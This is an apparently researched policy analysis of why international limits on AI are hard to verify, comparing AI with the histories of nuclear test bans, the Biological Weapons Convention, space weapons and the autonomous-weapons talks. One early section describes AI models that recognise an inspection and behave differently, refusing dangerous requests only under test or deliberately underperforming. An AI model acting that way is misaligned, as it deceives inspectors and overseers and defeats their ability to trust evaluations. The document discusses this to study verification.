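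American military plans show why it would be hard to verify that no AI system could authorise a nuclear launch. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command systems relies on AI to organise information for commanders, and one of its aims is to integrate nuclear command and control. A foreign inspector would have to trace the connections through some of the country's most secret software. Neither the United States nor China is likely to allow such an inspection.

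Some uses of AI are easy to check. For example, anyone can ask a public chatbot whether it is human. But testing public products reveals nothing about systems that a government or company runs in private, such as those used in a covert influence campaign.

### Capabilities and models that suspect a test

To check a limit on capabilities, inspectors need to know they are testing the right model, and neither side wants the other to steal its model or test questions. Confidential computing can help with both problems. Each side encrypts its material, the hardware runs a program both have approved, and only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that the technology is probably not secure against every government.

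A poor test is uninformative even if it runs on secure hardware. An AI model might behave differently when it is inspected, unlike a missile, whose neutron emissions stay the same. A model that recognises a test might refuse a dangerous request that it would carry out elsewhere, or deliberately do badly at a task. The definition of AI deception that the UN Scientific Advisory Board published in March 2026 includes misleading people about what a system can do.

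A treaty needs evidence of compliance as well as of violations. If a model behaves well in a test it may have recognised, inspectors cannot tell whether it would behave as well elsewhere. Its suspicion may not have improved its behaviour, and it might behave the same way in ordinary use if it is equally suspicious there.

Researchers would not have to rely on how a model behaves in tests if they could read its abilities and intentions directly from its internal workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that current techniques were inadequate for proving either to another party, and Fujimoto and Benz reached a similar conclusion a year later. Inspectors could instead examine training data, computer logs and records of real use, which also do not depend on test behavior, but all of these require more access.

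### Research that needs few chips

The restrictions on research in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be much harder to verify than its compute limits. Scher's team cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The team knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

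Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for covert projects, 12 for declared organisations, five for the use of declared chips and three for stopping the spread of AI models and algorithms. The mechanisms include AI systems that review code for forbidden research, auditors who work inside companies, and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Many would also intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

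Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the most capable models, which is a more manageable number to watch. New ideas also often have to work in large experiments before they are useful, and those need more chips. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, mostly because people and investors would obey the law, but calls the figure speculative.

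### The claim that AI is unverifiable

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" for three reasons: people can copy model weights instantly, they can train models covertly, and they cannot test for a dangerous capability without first building a system that might have it. The argument takes up only a few short paragraphs of a preliminary working paper, but many sceptics would make the same points.

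Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in moments. This is a serious problem for an agreement that tries to control existing models. It matters less for a limit on training, because copying a model does not produce a more capable one.

Small training runs are easier to hide than large ones. A run on a few dozen chips is almost impossible to detect from outside, but one that uses tens of thousands of chips for months needs a large site, a lot of electricity and many staff. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports Dasdan's claim for small runs and contradicts it for most large ones, although a determined government might still hide a large site.

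The objection about testing is the strongest. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so inspectors can confirm that a developer has crossed a capability limit only after the model has been built. Compute limits avoid this problem, but compute is an imperfect measure of capability.

Dasdan also overstates the contrast with earlier weapons. The paper classifies biological weapons as verifiable because their facilities are observable, but the Soviet Union hid the scale of its programme until 1989.

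Dasdan also argues, more convincingly, that better algorithms will gradually weaken any control based on hardware. Baker and colleagues largely agree. They doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, and see it as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

### Which obstacles research could remove

The next table sorts the main obstacles by what it would take to overcome them.

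| Obstacle | Research and money | Consent of states | No known solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged training records | Better tests, which outside experts then try to defeat | Access to the records | |
| No computers that both sides trust | Secure equipment and small data centres | Agreement on who guards them | |
| Too few sensors and tamper-evident seals | Design and mass production | Permission to install them | |
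| Incomplete register of existing chips | | Declarations and inspections | |
| Inspections and interviews | | Entry to sites and protection for witnesses | |
| AI in military command systems | | Access that states are unlikely to grant | |
| Small hidden data centres | | | Reliable detection |
| Models that recognise tests | | | Proof of how they behave elsewhere |
| Forbidden research on a few chips | | | Reliable detection |

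"No known solution" means that none was known as of late 2026. Research may still produce one, but governments could not count on that when deciding whether to negotiate.

The main obstacles to verifying a limit on very large training runs are in the first two columns. They are closely linked, because better technology reduces the access that inspectors need, which makes it easier for a government to consent. Consent is still needed, however good the technology is, because somebody has to install the sensors and check that they still work, and a government that refuses all foreign equipment in its data centres would prevent this.

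Technical limits on verification therefore do little to explain why there is no treaty based on a high compute threshold. Governments that badly wanted such a treaty could have begun with chip counts, inspections and interviews, and added better equipment later. These limits explain much better why there is no ban on dangerous capabilities or small-scale research, since full access to every declared site would still leave large gaps in verification.

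### Whether governments paid for the research

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed funding among the field's unmet needs. They suggested that it might come from AI safety institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They also asked for pilot projects and for experts to try to defeat the proposed methods. The UK AI Security Institute's work on confidential computing was one such pilot, but it tested only a small part of what a treaty would need.

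Governments had made little progress on verification even at home, where they could have developed checks without a rival's cooperation. In April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies to report their own training compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check the figures.

Cost does little to justify the delay. The optimistic estimate for hardware that could check compliance between states was tens of millions of dollars, less than 0.1% of the $120 billion that four million H100s would cost. Even at 100 times that amount, a government that believed a treaty lacked only verification would have had good reason to pay.

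Governments may have spent little for other reasons. Some experts had told them that the hardware was impossible, and the field had attracted serious political attention only since 2023. Intelligence agencies may also have paid for undisclosed work. The public record shows that verification research was a low priority, but not whether governments neglected it because they did not want a treaty or because they did not expect the research to succeed.

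## What governments did when technical objections were answered

Better verification has helped bring an arms control treaty into force at least once. In 1990 the United States ratified a limit on the size of nuclear tests after gaining the right to measure Soviet explosions at the test site. But in 1999 the Senate rejected a complete test ban, and further progress in detection did not lead the United States to ratify it. In talks on biological and space weapons, governments repeated the same objections for decades, partly because nobody had fully answered them.

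### The experts' agreement of 1958

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva to work out whether governments could police a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that governments could, using 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*.

Underground tests were harder to verify than tests in the air. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that drifts across borders. The CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban* records the scientists' view that posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would detect a one-kiloton explosion at heights of up to 10 kilometres by sampling fallout 5 to 20 days later. An underground explosion may release no debris, and its seismic waves can resemble those of an earthquake. The scientists expected their network to leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year as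 strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and only inspectors on the ground could identify them.

The scientists had relied on a single American underground test, and a new series of tests in October 1958 showed that explosions were harder to identify than they had thought. Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss the new data, which they saw as an American attempt to reopen a settled question.

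The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* gives some support to both sides, since the new data were real and officials also knew that verification would be a respectable reason for the talks to fail. James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists, told officials that the new measurements were considerably more reliable than the old ones. The officials also discussed how a collapse of the talks would look. The United States still formally linked a test ban to progress on disarmament, and one participant thought it would be in a "far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over controls rather than over that link.

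### Three inspections or seven

By late 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many times a year foreigners could inspect suspicious events on Soviet soil. President John F. Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States had cut its request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10 and that he had hoped for a similar concession in return. Khrushchev offered two or three. By March 1963 the United States had come down to seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to the Office of the Historian.

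The number of inspections mattered. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 earthquakes a year look like explosions and a cheater adds five secret tests. Inspectors who pick three of the 25 events at random have about a 50% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven visits, the chance is about 84%.

No seismologist could say whether 50% was enough. Daley describes the figures three and seven as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept. American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published that March, argued that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly suggested a total of 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more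 than four a year, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported that he and his British colleague still preferred a complete ban but would accept one "in three environments without inspection", according to the Office of the Historian. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground.

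A technical difficulty narrowed this treaty, because the negotiators banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. The American objection also looks largely sincere. The United States lowered its demand for inspections several times, and accepted a ban without inspectors as soon as the ban covered only tests it could monitor by itself.

But the narrower treaty suited people who wanted to go on developing weapons. It dealt with radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but let both countries keep testing underground, where they went on to set off hundreds of nuclear explosions. Better seismology might also have come too late to save the complete ban. After Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections, it no longer mattered whether three would have been enough.

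### A limit that better measurement rescued

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the agreement for 16 years. The Reagan administration said that seismic estimates of the size of Soviet tests were too uncertain, and that some of the tests had probably exceeded the limit.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, using a cable in a hole near the bomb as well as seismometers. They then negotiated a protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that gave each the right to make such measurements. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990.

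In this case a government named a problem, helped to solve it and then dropped its objection, but it gave up little by doing so. Both countries had said since 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit, which was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and still allowed weapons designers to do a great deal. The Reagan administration continued to oppose a complete ban, arguing that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. Better monitoring of data centres might likewise help governments to ratify a compute threshold high enough for them to accept, but help much less with a strict one.

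### The Senate's rejection of the complete ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Once the treaty is in force, a party can also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve.

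On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Ratification needed 67 votes in favour. Opponents said that nobody could detect very small tests, or larger ones muffled in an underground cavity. The Washington Post had reported on 3 October that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Some senators also complained that the treaty did not define a nuclear explosion, so Russia might think it allowed tiny ones. Others doubted that scientists could keep American warheads reliable without testing them, or objected to a permanent commitment. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms control treaties, questioned the treaty's verification and enforcement as well as its effect on the American stockpile.

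A fair-minded senator could have held these views in 1999. Most of the monitoring stations did not exist yet, and the programme for maintaining warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments was only a few years old. The treaty also bans nuclear explosions of any size, and no instrument can confirm that a country has set off none.

Later evidence answered much of the doubt about detecting secret nuclear tests. In 2002 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, once complete, could detect and identify explosions of about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It also found that a country that muffled its tests could not be confident of hiding one larger than one or two kilotons. In October 2006 the unfinished network picked up North Korea's first test, a blast of less than a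 kiloton.

By 2012, when the National Academies published a second report, governments had built most of the stations. The new committee concluded that in those same regions a cheater would have to keep even a fully muffled explosion below one kiloton to hold the chance of detection under 10%. It also found that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing if it paid for the necessary work. The committee thought Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy radically new strategic weapons without several tests of more than a kiloton.

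The Senate did not vote again. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never brought the treaty back to the floor, and in 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. The treaty is still not in force, so nobody can use its inspections.

The evidence that verification was mainly a convenient argument is this lack of movement and the 1999 vote. Senators of both parties had the same seismic evidence, yet only four Republicans supported the treaty and no Democrat voted against it. Many opponents wanted to keep the option of testing, an objection that no monitoring network could have answered. A sincere opponent could reply that the National Academies reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said that Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Very small explosions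 would break that standard, and the network cannot reliably detect them.

Richards and Zavales find in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues in monitoring a complete ban had all become apparent by 1963. Senators in 1999 were therefore raising a familiar problem, but about much smaller explosions. In 1958 the experts had worried about five-kiloton explosions, and by 2012 the dispute was about muffled tests of less than one kiloton. As detection improved, opponents demanded a higher standard.

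### Twenty-one ways to check for germ weapons

Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without provisions for verification, and tried to add them after the Cold War. In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts to examine possible verification methods from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assesses 21 methods, including satellite images, surveys of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and medical examinations of staff.

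The experts agreed that no single method could conclusively separate permitted from forbidden work. Some methods worked better in combination. For example, a laboratory's declaration of what it does gives a visiting inspector something to check. The experts concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. Three countries that had run two trial inspections, at a large vaccine plant and a pharmaceutical pilot plant, told the experts that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets, although the group thought the question needed more work.

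Governments responded after the expert group answered part of the objection. President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would promote new measures to make relevant activities more transparent, according to FAS's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1993). In 1994 the parties set up a second group to negotiate a legally binding text. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, called for measures that were reliable and cost-effective but as unintrusive as possible.

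By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. It combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. That July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating governments supported it as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

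### The American rejection of 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the text even with changes. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The Chemical Weapons Convention could rely on regular visits because relatively few plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work.

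The protocol would therefore have covered an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of those. Most visits would have been in countries with large biotechnology industries, and those countries were the least likely to be cheating. Mahley also feared for commercial secrets and for the American biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described.

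Much of this was a serious technical argument. Mahley said officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not produce reliable information. The 1993 expert group had reached a milder version of the same conclusion when it warned against relying on any single method. The United States had been raising its concerns since 1995, under a president who favored a protocol, so the Bush administration did not invent them.

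Other evidence suggests that better methods would not have satisfied the United States. Ambassador Mahley told the negotiators that "no modification" would let the proposed mechanisms achieve their objectives. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he acknowledged that investigations of suspicious sites might have some value, but he offered no replacement text based on them. He also denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. Countries also disagreed about issues unrelated to detection. Some wanted export controls on biological technology to end once the protocol was in force, which the United States refused to accept.

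Some American experts thought a flawed system was better than none. One was James Leonard, who had represented the United States in the 1971 talks on the original treaty. At the congressional hearing for which Mahley (2001) wrote *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Leonard argued that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear imperfections.

In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb as part of its defensive research. Foreign inspectors might have asked about such projects, so the fear of exposure was probably sincere. But that fear was a reason to oppose thorough inspections, while the other main complaint was that inspections would find too little. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year without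 agreement. The United States would have had less reason to end the mandate if it had objected only to the text.

### The return of verification in 2022

The parties did not formally discuss verification again for two decades. In December 2022 they created a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) lists methods that were not available in 2001, including open-source investigation and microbial forensics, which can help to trace where a germ came from. But the number of places to check had also grown. In 2022 some 17,000 institutions published research in biology.

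Inspection methods that work for other weapons also work poorly for biological ones. Inspectors of nuclear plants can weigh uranium and check whether any is missing, but microbes multiply, so a laboratory with a permitted amount could exceed it within hours. Revill thinks no affordable and politically acceptable system could guarantee detection, though a combination of measures could give governments much more confidence than they have now.

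Budgets also indicate how much governments want verification. The convention's budget for 2023 was $2.1 million. In 2022, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections alone.

Russia and China told the working group in 2023 that they supported some form of routine inspections, while the United States still doubted their value. The United States held the same position as 22 years earlier, despite new methods and three changes of president. Its main reason, the number of laboratories, had also become stronger.

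### Trump's proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the ban on biological weapons, with the help of a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) calls this a meaningful change in rhetoric from a country that had long resisted such proposals. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

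AI could help people compare reports, publications, patents and purchases, and decide where to ask questions. It cannot give inspectors a right of entry, and it needs data that governments often withhold. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange voluntary annual reports on their laboratories and related activities. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 74 of the 113 countries that had submitted reports in 2025 kept them restricted. A system trained on the public reports would mostly examine the countries with the least to hide.

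The United States did little to develop the idea over the following months. It submitted no working paper to the group's December meeting, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Instead it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI might support the convention. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures" but returned to verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks, without mentioning AI. The speakers avoided a question about how anyone would test such a system. The Trench also reports a rumour that the health secretary had added the proposal to Trump's speech late in the drafting.

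Two facts suggest the proposal was sincere: a senior official came to Geneva, which is rare at these meetings, and the United States stayed in the talks. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the parties agreed that a new group should take up compliance and verification after the 2027 review conference. The United States wanted that group to look only at the duties to destroy existing biological weapons and not to make or keep any. This would have kept arguments about trade and technical aid out of verification, but many governments wanted a wider scope. In August American delegates questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), so the new tool had changed American statements about verification more than American willingness to sign an agreement.

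Russia's support was also weaker than its praise suggests. It blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting in December 2025, and CBW Events names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected to the draft report's direction in recent sessions.

By the end of August 2026 negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of that report, formally or informally. The remaining disputes included the role of consensus, trade restrictions and whether verification should be binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as deeply contested. The group's last session was due to begin on 7 December. Even if it succeeded completely, the result would be a recommendation to hold more talks on verification, 35 years after the parties first asked experts to study it.

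### The draft treaty on weapons in space

In February 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in outer space, which they revised in 2014. It would go further than the 1967 ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The draft defines a weapon in space as a device "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space or on Earth, or to harm people or the environment. It leaves verification to a possible later protocol.

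The United States objected that nobody could verify a ban on weapons in space, and that the definition of a weapon was hard to apply because a repair satellite can also be used as one. The draft treaty also allowed countries to develop and stockpile anti-satellite missiles on the ground. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in January 2007, a year before it proposed the treaty.

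These were good objections to the draft, and the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s had run into the same problem. But in 2006 the Bush administration had announced that it would oppose new legal regimes that sought to limit American access to or use of space. Even if Russia and China had supplied perfect definitions and inspections, the United States would still have had a stated reason to refuse.

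In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, air or sea, and asked other countries to do the same. This rule avoided most of the difficulties in the Russian and Chinese draft, because a missile smashing a satellite is easy to recognise and radar can track the debris. That December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it, complaining that it did nothing about weapons placed in orbit, where they expected the United States to have the advantage.

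## The autonomous weapons talks as a test of both explanations

Governments' talks on autonomous weapons were the closest they came to negotiating a ban on a use of AI. They have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, but eleven weeks later the treaty's members could not agree to negotiate binding rules on these weapons.

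### Four definitions

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A soldier might send a drone into a valley to destroy any tank it recognises. An ordinary guided missile is different because a person chooses the target before firing. Many weapons fall in between. Some warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and some drones steer themselves for the last kilometre after a pilot chooses the target.

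Governments disagreed for years about how to define autonomous weapons. The table compares three national definitions with that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Source | Definition, in brief | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023) | Once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Covers some defensive weapons already in service |
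| ICRC | Selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | Similar to the American definition |
| Russia (papers for the expert group) | Unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator | Seems to leave out drones that are themselves munitions and explode on impact |
| China (position paper of 2018) | Lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people did not expect | Leaves out any weapon with a working off switch |

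In 2018 China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. This was easy to support because China's definition covered only weapons that could not be stopped, which few armies would want. Russia's wording would protect later versions of a type of weapon it has used heavily in Ukraine, if those versions chose their own targets.

The United States could accept a broad definition because its own rule is easy to meet. The Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets American officials decide what is appropriate. The ICRC combines a similar definition with much stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A government can therefore protect its weapons either by excluding them from a treaty's definition or by weakening the treaty's requirements.

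### From informal meetings to an agreed text

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the CCW's members then set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, which did not define the weapons. Serious drafting began after 2023, when the members told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

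Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, combined governments' proposals into a single draft and kept revising it. By December 2025, this draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could still count as autonomous if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

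Outsiders doubted that this would succeed. In October 2025, Liu (2025) listed the definition among the main disagreements in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's mandate, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the US and Russia had put an agreement in doubt. The group adopted its report by consensus that night, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

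Paragraph 25 of the report covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find a target, choose it and attack it with deadly effect while no human operator intervenes. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair had recorded earlier that day that the group understood the paragraph to depend on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. Such wording might have exempted a drone designed to destroy radars even if it could also target people.

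The chair also explained how specific a human's choice of targets has to be. Soldiers who identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon to attack it have chosen a specific group of targets. The weapon counts as autonomous if they give it a category, such as tanks, and it determines which ones to attack.

Some questions remained open. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) objects to the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Under the older phrase, a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, for example, would not count, because the battery can fire without it. Modern armies connect many sensors and computers in networks, and the ones that find or confirm a target may change from one attack to the next. Under the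 new phrase, it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination is the weapon. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

### How far governments agreed

The United States praised the definition a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, the US delegate said that consensus on the definition had "long eluded us" and that the new text was flexible and clear. Russia welcomed the report as a whole and hoped that the conference would endorse it, and neither country asked for a different definition.

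Agreement was easier because the definition had no legal effect. The chair called it a working characterisation. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, said it accepted paragraph 25 as a description that did not prejudice future understandings, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Some governments might have reopened the definition if it had determined which of their weapons were illegal.

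Governments agreed much less about what to forbid. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, called paragraph 25 of the draft "workable and principled". The ICRC also asked governments to keep two provisions: a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. Brazil complained in September that the final report lacked both. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

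These deletions are hard to reconcile with the view that governments were waiting for more exact language. The group removed "predictable" and "reliable", which need further definition but give engineers something to test. Governments that wanted precision could have proposed numbers or test procedures instead.

Russia also objected to having common rules at all. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia wanted each state to decide how humans should control the weapons, and took the same position in the Security Council later that month.

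### What governments said about verification

A rule on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A software update could remove a drone's need for a pilot's approval before each attack, and the drone would look the same from outside. But the United States, Russia and China did not mention this problem in their September statements on what to do next. The chair's summary of the report covered human control, reducing risks and accountability, but not states inspecting one another.

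France told the meeting that the report contained "verification measures". It probably meant checks each government would carry out on its own weapons, such as testing and legal reviews. Türkiye came closer to discussing inspections when it insisted that the report did not require anyone to share source code or training data. Foreign inspectors would probably need some access of that kind to find out whether a weapon could attack without approval.

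This silence is only weak evidence that verification did not matter. The CCW's existing protocols, including the one on blinding lasers, do not provide for routine inspections, so delegates had little reason to expect them in one on autonomous weapons.

### The conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty put forward two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

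The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a procedural dispute over the rights of observers. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia opposed letting observers take part, among them civil society groups and the European Union, and that delegates went on to meet informally.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but the text grew weaker as supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States.

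| Time | Task proposed for the expert group | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Schialer's original plan |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | All the main terms in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mainly to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
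| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions | Supporters first kept, then dropped, a presumption that it would be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No commitment to a binding result |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiations, prohibitions or restrictions mentioned |

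Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. That version no longer included a promise of a treaty, so Russia was refusing to negotiate even a document that might be voluntary.

The final mandate is slightly stronger than the 2023 one because governments asked for an instrument rather than just its elements. But they did not say whether it would be binding or what it would forbid, and any member can block it.

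### How well Løvold's account holds up

Other reports confirm the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, also describes Russian objections, an all-night session that ended just before 5:00, and a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might create no legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Associated Press described the outcome more mildly, as an agreement to extend the talks.

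The evidence that Russia objected to particular words is thinner. The final meetings were closed, and only one of these accounts, Løvold's, identifies the words. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund whose staff have campaigned for limits on these weapons. The UN's draft report, written before the all-night session, did not blame any government for the deadlock, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

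However, Russia's public statements make the account plausible. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to say the time had come for restrictive or prohibitive measures. A delegation with that position would naturally object to both phrases.

The American role is less clear than Løvold's title suggests. The United States wanted a non-binding instrument, and Løvold describes it as weakening the text alongside Russia. But in the early hours of Saturday, the reported objections came from Russia. Because Russia refused first, the United States did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked a promise of a binding protocol, or whether it would have accepted the 2:00 version, which left the legal status open.

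### Cause of the opposition or expression of it

A shared definition was not enough to start negotiations. The United States praised the definition but still opposed a binding treaty. Russia had complained in 2025 about the lack of agreed terminology, but after the group settled on a definition, it said its position on regulation "remains unchanged".

The governments that wanted a treaty did not need a settled definition either. In September 2025, when the definition was still in dispute, 42 countries called the unfinished draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 countries did.

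Governments' opposition therefore looks more like the cause of the long argument over definitions than its result. The narrow Chinese and Russian definitions suited those countries' interests, and the group settled on a broader one fairly quickly once it had a common draft. But the years before 2023 involved real difficulties as well as obstruction. Sari's example of a network shows that it can be hard to say where a weapon ends, and the American delegate mentioned how hard it was to write a definition that was neither too broad nor too narrow.

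A defender of the technical explanation could reply that governments had defined autonomous weapons but had not settled which ones to ban. The planned treaty would have prohibited some and regulated the rest, and the experts had not agreed how much human control would make a weapon acceptable. The United States said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when an army should review a system it has modified.

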